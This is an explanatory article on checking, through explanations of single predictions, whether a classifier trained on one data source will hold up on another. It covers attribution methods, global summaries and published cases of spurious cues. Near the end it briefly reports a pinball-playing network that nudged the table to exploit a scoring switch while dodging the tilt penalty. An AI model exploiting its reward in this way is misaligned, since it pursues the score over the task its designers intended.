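# Explaining single predictions to check whether a model's training covers its test data

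## What is being checked, and with what kind of explanation?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "horse" or "car" to a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to training data, which consist of inputs with their correct labels. To estimate how well the classifier works, developers set aside some labelled examples before training and afterwards measure its held-out accuracy, the share of those examples it labels correctly. A classifier with high held-out accuracy can still fail in use, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, and the data in use often do not. Researchers have therefore proposed a further check, which is to explain individual predictions, see what the classifier based them on, and judge whether that basis will hold for the new data.

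### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Training examples come from the training distribution, and the inputs a model receives in use come from the test distribution. When the two distributions match, held-out accuracy is a sound estimate of performance in use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, constructed a case in which they differ. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews labelled positive or negative. In the training and held-out data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so it weakly predicted the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and so did not predict the label. They then repeatedly trained random forests (classifiers that pool the votes of many decision trees) until they had pairs whose held-out accuracy agreed to within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by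 at least 5%, which made it impossible to pick the better model of a pair from held-out accuracy.

The gap can be far wider. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated task in which shape determines the label, while colour matches the label most of the time in training and fails to match it just as often in the test data. When colour matched the label in 98% of training examples, an ordinarily trained classifier reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data but 14% on the test data. A predictor that used only shape scored about 85% on both. Held-out examples from the training source would not have revealed the problem, because colour would have matched the label just as often in them.

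Most real changes of source are milder than that, and held-out accuracy is still informative. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on image collections that included satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, and found that accuracy on the old source strongly correlated with accuracy on the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports exceptions, including a widely used set of tissue images, where models that did better on the old source did worse on the new one. A high held-out score is therefore often a good sign for accuracy on a different source, but not a guarantee.

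Inputs from the new source are usually plentiful, but without their labels a developer cannot determine the classifier's accuracy on them unless they assume something about how the two sources differ. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this holds even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs. Accuracy depends on the correct labels of the new inputs, and the same inputs are compatible with different labels. In their example, the inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and the new source mixes the curves in different proportions. Each input may keep its old chance of belonging to each class, or one class may have become more common while each class looks as it did before. The classifier's error rate differs between these two cases even though the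 inputs are identical.

Practical methods make some such assumption, often without stating it. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. It then predicts that accuracy on the new source will equal the share of new inputs above the same threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this type, found that they fail where subgroups of the data carry a strong misleading correlation, as with the colour feature above. Confidence is a poor guide there because a model can assign high confidence to a prediction that relies on colour, and this is the best reason to examine the grounds of a prediction as well.

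### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Writing $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, separate two kinds that matter most here:

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same, so $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$ but $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. An example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.
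- **Concept shift**: the relation itself changes, so $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. People may come to count as spam an email that they used to accept, a possibility that *Machine Learning Q and AI* mentions.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems in which the input causes the label, but many writers, including Garg and colleagues, drop that restriction. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision are mostly in the inputs, since people label pictures consistently, while tabular data often has shifts in the relation between the inputs and the label, because columns that would have explained the label are missing.

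The colour example is hard to classify. If shape alone determines the label, the correct answer for each coloured shape stays the same and only the frequency of each combination changes, which is covariate shift. Yet for a model that looks only at colour, the link between its evidence and the label has reversed. Colour is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this by splitting the input into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label differs. On this definition, nobody can tell from the training data alone that a feature is spurious. For example, a photographer's watermark is a good clue as long as the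 test pictures come from the same archive.

### Two senses of coverage

Coverage is the degree to which training prepared a model for the test distribution. It can mean that the training data contained inputs like a given test input (input coverage), or that the model learned a rule that remains valid for that input (rule coverage).

Input coverage and rule coverage can each occur without the other. Suppose two classifiers are trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, and nearly all the training 3s are red and nearly all the 8s green. One learns to use colour and classifies a green 3 as an 8, even though the training data included some green 3s, so this case has input coverage without rule coverage. The other learns to use shape. It classifies a blue 3 correctly, provided the unfamiliar colour does not disrupt how it processes shape, and this case has rule coverage without input coverage because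 the training data had no blue digits.

Trained systems have both kinds of gap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that had plenty of horse photographs in its training data but relied mainly on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of some of them. More horse photographs of the same sort would not have fixed this. The paper also describes a neural network that played the video game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When the network lost the ball late in the game, it sometimes kept steering the paddle into the side wall and never launched a new ball. The researchers attributed this to too little training data with the board almost cleared of bricks, so more late-game frames might well have fixed it.

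A model can also seem to have learned a general rule when its training included similar inputs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, does well on drawings and paintings, and many took this as a sign that it had learned rules that hold across styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), built a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions. They ran it on about 200 million images of the kind CLIP trains on and found that at least 7.9%, some 16 million, were renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. An earlier study had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training set and found that CLIP still did well, but many other drawings and paintings remained. Whether training covers a test image therefore depends on how similar a training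 image must be to count.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure a closely related pair of quantities on datasets. They consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in test. Diversity shift comes from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of features that occur in only one of the two environments, and correlation shift from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of features that occur in both but go with different labels:

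$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Most of the benchmark datasets they measured had a lot of one kind of shift and little of the other, and most training methods designed for shifted data beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups of datasets. Which gap a model has therefore matters in practice. These numbers describe a pair of datasets, but coverage also depends on the model. The same correlation shift ruins the classifier that relies on colour but doesn't affect the one that relies on shape.

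The distinction also applies to language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests both cases. In one experiment, an irrelevant date marks the correct answers, so the model can learn a wrong rule. In another, every correct answer to a maths problem lies between 1 and 5, so much of the real task is missing from training. Large-scale pretraining does not eliminate wrong rules. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) finds that modern pretrained image encoders do not solve the problem in medical imaging, and gives the example of a classifier for collapsed lungs that can rely on the chest drains used to treat them.

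### How a feature attribution works

Learning which rule a model applied to an input requires an explanation of its prediction for that input. The usual kind is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature (a word, a pixel, or a column in a table) for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a second image, called a heatmap.

A toy model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, can illustrate how the main methods work. For the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 5$, the output is 11. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and average 2 and 1 over the data, so that the average output is 5.

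*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) explains a prediction by its gradient, which is the slope of the predicted probability with respect to each feature at that input. A positive entry means a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and the size of the entry is the strength of the effect. For the toy model, the gradient is (2, 1) whatever the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that a slope describes how the output would change nearby, not what produced it. Where the probability is flat, the gradient is zero even if the model is certain of its answer.

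**LIME.** The method of Ribeiro and colleagues needs no access to the model's interior:

1. Break the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed (some of these look like nothing in the training data).
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original $x$, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
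5. Fit a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ parts to the recorded outputs, minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ lists which parts are present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In the toy case, suppose "removing" a feature means setting it to its average. The four possible copies then have outputs 5, 7, 9 and 11. The linear function $5 + 2z'_1 + 4z'_2$ fits these exactly, so the scores are its coefficients, 2 and 4. For a real model the fit is only approximate, and the choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

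**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show why removing one feature at a time will not do. Take the expression "1 OR 1". Hide either value and the result is still certainly 1, so each value on its own appears to contribute nothing. The remedy is to consider every subset of features. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, minus the average output. With $n$ features in the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

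$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

For "1 OR 1", each value gets a score of 1/8. The scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Here the prediction is 1 and the average is 3/4, the chance of a 1 when both values are unknown, so the scores add up to 1/4.

For the toy model, knowing only $x_1$ gives an expected output of $2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 7$, so $v(\{1\}) = 2$. Knowing only $x_2$ gives $2 \cdot 2 + 5 = 9$, so $v(\{2\}) = 4$, and knowing both gives $v = 6$. The scores are therefore $\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6-4) = 2$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(4-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6-2) = 4$, which sum to $11 - 5 = 6$. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses the shortcut for linear models with independent inputs, where each score is the coefficient times the feature's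 distance from its mean. Other models need the full sum, which doubles in length with each added feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko approximate it by sampling.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Lapuschkin and colleagues start from the output of a neural network and pass it backwards, layer by layer. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and each neuron $i$ below it contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation, then

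$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Under the conservation rule, each neuron passes down exactly the score it received, so the input scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. In the toy model, which is a single neuron, the scores are the contributions $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ and $1 \cdot 5 = 5$.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | What the scores add up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
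| Gradient | 2 | 1 | nothing in particular |
| LIME, with averages for removed features | 2 | 4 | 11 − 5, here |
| Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 11 − 5, always prediction minus average |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 6 | 5 | 11, the output |

Even for a two-term sum, then, the methods disagree about which feature mattered more. They are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of small changes, the Shapley value compares the input with the average input, and relevance propagation (in this case) compares it with zero. Saying "the model used this feature" is therefore imprecise without specifying the measure. For example, if $x_1$ had been exactly 2, its Shapley value would have been zero, even though the model always doubles $x_1$.

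An explanation may also consist of training examples instead of features. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how much the model's behaviour on one input depends on a particular training example.

### The check as an inference

Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number strongly correlated with the label, in the training and the validation data alike. Held-out accuracy would have rewarded a model for using it. An attribution would have put the number on the list of reasons, and anyone who knows how hospitals hand out such numbers could have drawn the conclusion. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

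1. The model used feature F for this prediction.
2. F will not carry the label in the test data.
3. So the model is not equipped for those data.

The explanation only supports the claim that the model uses a feature, and it has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. A model can also rely on a feature to different degrees. For example, it may give some weight to the patient number but reach the same diagnosis without it. In their simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as untrustworthy only if it changed when they removed the untrustworthy features.

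The claim about the test data comes from a person. Attributions don't contain it, and Garg and colleagues proved that it cannot be inferred from the unlabelled inputs without some further assumption. The check still needs that assumption, but puts it in a form that a doctor or an engineer may be able to judge ("the other hospital numbers its patients differently"), which seems to be most of the check's appeal. If nobody knows how F will behave in the new data, the inference cannot be completed, however good the explanation.

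The conclusion is that the training lacks rule coverage. It doesn't bear on input coverage, since the patient with the telltale number may be typical. An explanation that lists no suspicious features is not yet evidence of rule coverage. A single explanation also shows only that the model used the number for one patient, which isn't enough to tell whether the number drives its predictions for everyone else.

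## How do explanations of one prediction differ from explanations of the whole model?

A local explanation explains a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as whether the patient number drives its predictions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, distinguish the two by what goes into them. A local explanation $E(f, x)$ takes the model $f$ and a single input $x$, while a global explanation $E(f, \mathcal{D})$ takes the model and a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

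A feature attribution is local, meaning that it explains one prediction, while a global explanation describes the whole model. A global explanation can be an average of attributions over many inputs, or a simple model that imitates the original. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, define a third kind, a set of rules that generally hold across all inputs or a well-defined part of them. An average or an imitation depends on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, usually the training data, as well as on the model $f$.

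For a linear model, explanations of one prediction and of the whole model hardly differ, because the model applies the same weight vector to every input. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of iris flowers. Their linear classifier uses sepal width to separate one species from two others, for every flower. Their nonlinear classifier uses a different combination of sepal width and length for each flower, so nobody can learn its rule from one case.

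A second illustration is a neural network that recognises ships. For some photographs the wheelhouse mattered most, for others the sails or the bow. The average of the heatmaps marks only the centre of the image. This average is correct, but it shows where ships tend to be in photographs, not how the network recognises any of them.

### An average over which inputs?

An average can also hide a rule that the model uses rarely on one set of inputs and often on another. Suppose a model outputs the feature $x_1$ when a switch is off and the feature $x_2$ when it is on. Both features are standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), independent of each other and of the switch. The switch is on for 2% of training inputs and 60% of test inputs.

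With the switch held fixed, the Shapley value of the feature in use equals the feature's own value, since its average is 0, and the other feature's Shapley value is 0. A common global summary is each feature's mean absolute Shapley value. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the summary for $x_2$ is $0.02 \times 0.80$ in training and $0.60 \times 0.80$ at test.

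| Inputs | Switch on | Mean absolute score of $x_1$ | Mean absolute score of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 2% | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Test | 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The model is the same in both rows. A developer who saw only the first would conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters, and might never ask whether it is reliable in the new data, where 60% of predictions depend on it entirely. Held-out accuracy would also barely reveal a problem with $x_2$, since getting every input with the switch on wrong would lower it by only two percentage points.

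Recomputing the summary on test inputs helps, but the reference point has to come from the test inputs too. The switch would normally count as a feature, and the Shapley values would compare each input with the training average. For an input with the switch on, the scores are then $0.49x_1$ and $0.51x_2$ (the switch gets the rest), even though $x_1$ has no effect on the output. $x_1$ gets a score because, with the switch unknown, the model would almost certainly have used it. Averaged over the test inputs, these scores come to 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, so the wrong feature still ranks first. Taking the reference from the test inputs as well restores the averages to 0.32 and 0.48. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that anyone who publishes attributions should report such choices, and this example seems a good reason to do so.

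Some global measures require labels, which a developer usually lacks for the test inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, score each feature by how much it reduces the model's error, and show that this score is an average of local Shapley values, $\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{XY}[\phi_i(v_{f,X,Y})]$, where $v_{f,X,Y}$ measures the reduction in error on one example $X$ with label $Y$.

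Real models behave like the switch example. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019) modelled the risk of death over twenty years from 79 features of 14,407 people and computed Shapley values for each person. Some features with a low average score were extremely important for some people, typically those with a medical measurement far out of range. The average combines how strong an effect is with how common it is, so they recommend plotting one dot per person instead.

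Another common summary is a curve that shows how the average output changes as one feature varies. In the switch example, the training curve for $x_2$ has a slope of 0.02, although the true slope is 1 for 2% of the inputs and 0 for the rest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls this loss aggregation bias and usually attributes it to interactions between features. It proposes a level of explanation between single predictions and the whole model, with a separate curve for each region of the input space. *Effector* (2024), a software package for such curves, scores how much variation each average leaves out and uses the score to decide whether to split the inputs into regions. Splitting on the switch would give two exact curves, however often the switch is on.

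Some global explanations cover every possible input instead of averaging over inputs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a set of features $S$ as a local sufficient reason for an input $x$ if fixing those features at their values in $x$ guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. $S$ is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every possible $x$. If the switch model answered yes or no according to the sign of its output, the switch and $x_1$ would suffice for an input with the switch off, but the global set would need all three features even if the switch were on only once in a million inputs. The global set does not show how the model uses $x_2$ or how often, and for an image classifier it would probably include nearly every pixel. Bassan and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions, that the smallest global set is harder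 to compute than the smallest local one for linear models, but easier for decision trees and neural networks.

### What one explanation leaves out

A local explanation can describe a rare rule exactly, but only if someone inspects an input to which the rule applies. In the switch example, the rule applies to one training input in fifty. A developer who picks inputs at random needs to inspect 35 for an even chance of seeing one of these, and 149 for a 95% chance.

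It is also unclear how far an explanation applies beyond its own input. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) generally expect LIME-style approximations to fit worse as the neighbourhood around the input widens. Plumb and colleagues use a step function to illustrate a problem with narrow neighbourhoods. If a model approves every loan above a certain income, its output is flat almost everywhere, so a narrow explanation gives income a score of zero, as a gradient would, even though income is the only input that matters. A rule would capture the step easily but do worse on smooth effects.

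Even within its neighbourhood, an explanation that fits well on average may not fit well at the input itself. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares the error of local approximations with that of a reference predictor. In one experiment, the approximations' advantage over the reference predictor was markedly smaller near the input they were meant to explain than across the whole neighbourhood.

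### Choosing which predictions to explain

Since one explanation is not enough and nobody will read thousands, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a few. Their method, SP-LIME, works as follows:

1. Explain each of $n$ inputs with LIME and put the absolute weights in a matrix $W$, with a row per input and a column per feature.
2. Give each feature $j$ an importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so that features used in many explanations count for more.
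3. Define the coverage of a set of inputs $V$ as the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations, $c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\exists i \in V : W_{ij} > 0]\, I_j$. (This is coverage of features by explanations, not coverage of test data by training.)
4. Add the input that raises $c(V)$ most, and repeat until $V$ holds $B$ inputs, where $B$ is the number of explanations a person is willing to read.

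Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

In a sample of 1,000 training inputs from the switch example, 20 have the switch on. With the switch again held fixed, the importance of $x_1$ is about $\sqrt{980 \times 0.80} = 28$ and that of $x_2$ is about $\sqrt{20 \times 0.80} = 4$. The first pick is an input with the switch off. Another one like it would add nothing, so the second pick has the switch on. Two random picks would include an input with the switch on only 4% of the time.

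Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on their pairs of classifiers with equal held-out accuracy by having a simulated user choose the better classifier in each pair. When the user saw only a few explanations, those picked by SP-LIME led to the right choice much more often than those picked at random. SP-LIME also helped crowd workers who compared two text classifiers on six documents each.

However, the method can pick only from the inputs it receives, so it misses any rule that none of them triggers. LIME needs no labels, so a developer can add test inputs to the pool. The method also measures coverage by feature, not by rule. If $x_1$ raised the output for one group and lowered it for another, a single pick would cover both, because $W$ holds absolute values.

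Plumb and colleagues object that, even after selection, each explanation still misses effects like the income threshold. A reader must also decide which of the selected explanations applies to a new input. MAPLE, the method Plumb and colleagues propose, addresses this with a forest of decision trees. It weights each training example by how often that example lands in the same leaf as the explained input. A stored explanation is suitable for a new input if that input looks likely under those weights.

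For images, Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to compare patches across pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues instead cluster whole heatmaps.

### Matching the explanation to the question

The number of explanations a person needs depends on the question. Chen and colleagues measured this by training a program, which they call an agent, to answer questions using the same material a human participant would see. The agent's accuracy indicates how much of the answer the material contains.

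The global question was whether a model's training data contained a particular error. In the faulty datasets, 10% of the people with incomes above $50,000 had their age recorded as 38, the average, instead of their true age. The agent saw a number of inputs and the model's predictions for them, with or without explanations. The last column gives the accuracy of people who saw 1,000 inputs as scatter plots.

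| Material | 1 input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 63.2% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

One set of Shapley values was only slightly more useful than a prediction alone, while a hundred sets were almost enough to answer the question. Whether training covers the test data is also a question about the whole model, so a few explanations that raise no suspicion are probably weak evidence of coverage. People did far worse than the agent with the same material, so readers may miss the answer even when the explanations contain it.

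The ranking reversed for one of their local questions, which was whether the output would rise if a given feature increased. With LIME the agent reached 99.7%, but with Shapley values only 64.9%, against 60.3% with no explanation. People scored 69% with LIME and 41% with Shapley values. Shapley values did worse because they compare the input with an average. If the output falls by 2 for each unit of a feature, an input with a below-average value gets a positive score for that feature, yet raising the feature would lower the output. A local explanation therefore helps with a local question only if it measures the relevant quantity.

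### Simple stand-ins for the whole model

Developers who want a view of the whole model often fit a simpler model to its outputs and study that instead. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, write the usual procedure as

$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\bigl[\ell(E(x), B^*(x))\bigr],$$

where $B^*$ is the original model, $\mathcal{E}$ a family of simple models, $\ell$ a penalty for disagreement and $p(x)$ the distribution of inputs. The stand-in only has to match the model on $p(x)$. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are perfectly correlated, the model answers yes when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the stand-in answers yes when $x_1 \geq 0$. The two agree on every input. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, they agree on only half.

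This is a problem for anyone checking a model against new data. If colour and shape always matched in training, a stand-in model that used shape would perfectly imitate, on that data, a classifier that used colour. The developer would think the classifier used shape and approve it, but it would fail on new data where colour and shape didn't match.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified versions of small language models. They trained a two-layer network on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep, and measured how well it predicted closing brackets. They then simplified its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier brackets it draws on, by compressing the vectors involved to four dimensions. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, the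 simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often made different predictions, so a developer relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

A simplified model can also do better than the original. In a second simplification, the network attended only to the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

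Larger models that predicted the next character of Java code gave similar results. Simplified stand-ins matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In those cases, simplifying one attention component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

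Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the coarse features that are enough for familiar data, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but loses finer ones that the model needs for unfamiliar data. They used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is an open question.

A simple stand-in for a model can match it as closely on new data as on the range it was trained on. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices on the middle 80% of the income range, then used a linear model to imitate it. The linear model accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs on that range, only 29% on the lowest tenth of incomes, and again about 65% on the highest tenth. But the linear model predicted prices on the highest tenth better than the network did,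 so how closely a stand-in matches a model doesn't indicate how well the model will predict.

Even within familiar data, a global stand-in can match the model better for some subgroups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 13.5% between stand-ins' average accuracy in reproducing a model's decisions and their accuracy for particular subgroups. If a poorly matched subgroup makes up a larger share of the test data than of the training data, the overall match will fall even though no individual input is unusual.

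Lakkaraju and colleagues propose fitting the stand-in to match the model as closely as possible under the worst of a set of shifts, each of which moves a few features by a limited amount. If a stand-in uses $x_1$ where the model uses $x_2$, moving $x_1$ alone reveals the mismatch. On medical, criminal justice and education data, their stand-ins lost much less of their match to the model under shift than standard explanations did. But someone has to choose the set of shifts in advance, and the method doesn't protect against changes outside it.

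## When has inspecting single predictions exposed a model unfit for new data?

Researchers have found unfit models by inspecting single predictions in text, photographs, X-rays and factory inspection. In the convincing cases, an explanation suggests what the model relies on, and the researchers test this by changing that part of the input and observing the output. They then use what they know about the new data to forecast that the model will fail there. Some researchers also had labelled data from a new source, so they could check the forecast.

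### Newsgroup posts

In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. It labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. But when they explained one of its predictions, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. With the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted a lot.

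None of this would help with text from elsewhere. To check, the researchers collected 819 web pages for each class. They also trained a second classifier after manually deleting many of the features they expected not to carry over.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier has higher held-out accuracy than the cleaned one but does worse on the web pages, where it is little better than guessing. The researchers then asked crowd workers, who were not machine learning experts, which of the two would do better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six posts, with at most six words per explanation. The workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier whichever explanation method they saw, and did best with LIME explanations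 of posts selected by SP-LIME.

This task was easier than the one a developer faces. The workers knew that one classifier was better and only had to say which, and the researchers had created the difference by removing words that look odd in an explanation. The workers also ranked the classifiers without estimating their accuracy, so they did not have to foresee that the cleaned classifier would still get almost a third of the web pages wrong.

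In a second experiment, closer to real use, workers looked at ten explanations of the original classifier's predictions and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. New workers repeated this for two more rounds, and each round took the workers 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. Since deleting the marked words improved accuracy on this new source, those words had probably contributed to the original classifier's errors there.

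The explanations also seem to have helped people notice a problem that they missed when looking at the data alone. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection, without explanations, and did not notice it. Many researchers had published classifiers for these posts that would not have worked on other text.

### Huskies and wolves

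In a better-known experiment from the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When tested on 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing explanations of the same ten predictions.

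| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow, probably because both mistakes pointed to it, but everyone who did also guessed at other patterns. After seeing the explanations, all but two students named the snow, and with more certainty. Three still trusted the classifier, so at least one of them had named the snow. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from having a second look. The researchers also built this classifier to fail, so the study tests whether people can read an explanation, not how often explanations uncover flaws in ordinary models.

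### A tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a horse classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. They compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in an image, and the other was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. Averaged over all classes, the network scored 72.12 and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99 on average precision, which rewards a model for ranking the right images above the others. On horses the two almost tied, at 81.60 and 80.45.

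The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's marked the bottom left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, mostly because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

The researchers confirmed the suspicion with two edits. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. The second edit is stronger evidence because erasing something can lower a score just by disturbing the picture, but a random disturbance would be very unlikely to make the classifier label a car as a horse.

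Lapuschkin and colleagues forecast that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world pictures, which lack the tag. They didn't test this on a new collection of horse pictures. The size of the drop in performance is hard to guess because four-fifths of the benchmark's horse pictures also lack the tag, so the classifier must have had other clues, such as the hurdles at riding competitions. In a small test of the same kind of forecast for boats, which the classifier recognised by the water at the bottom of the picture, it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

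A forecast also depends on which new data the developer has in mind. The same paper describes a network that learned to play a pinball video game. As training went on, its heatmaps stopped marking the flippers. The network was nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch, gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. This strategy is excellent in that game, but it would fail after an update that limited nudging, or on a real pinball machine, which tilts after a few strong shoves.

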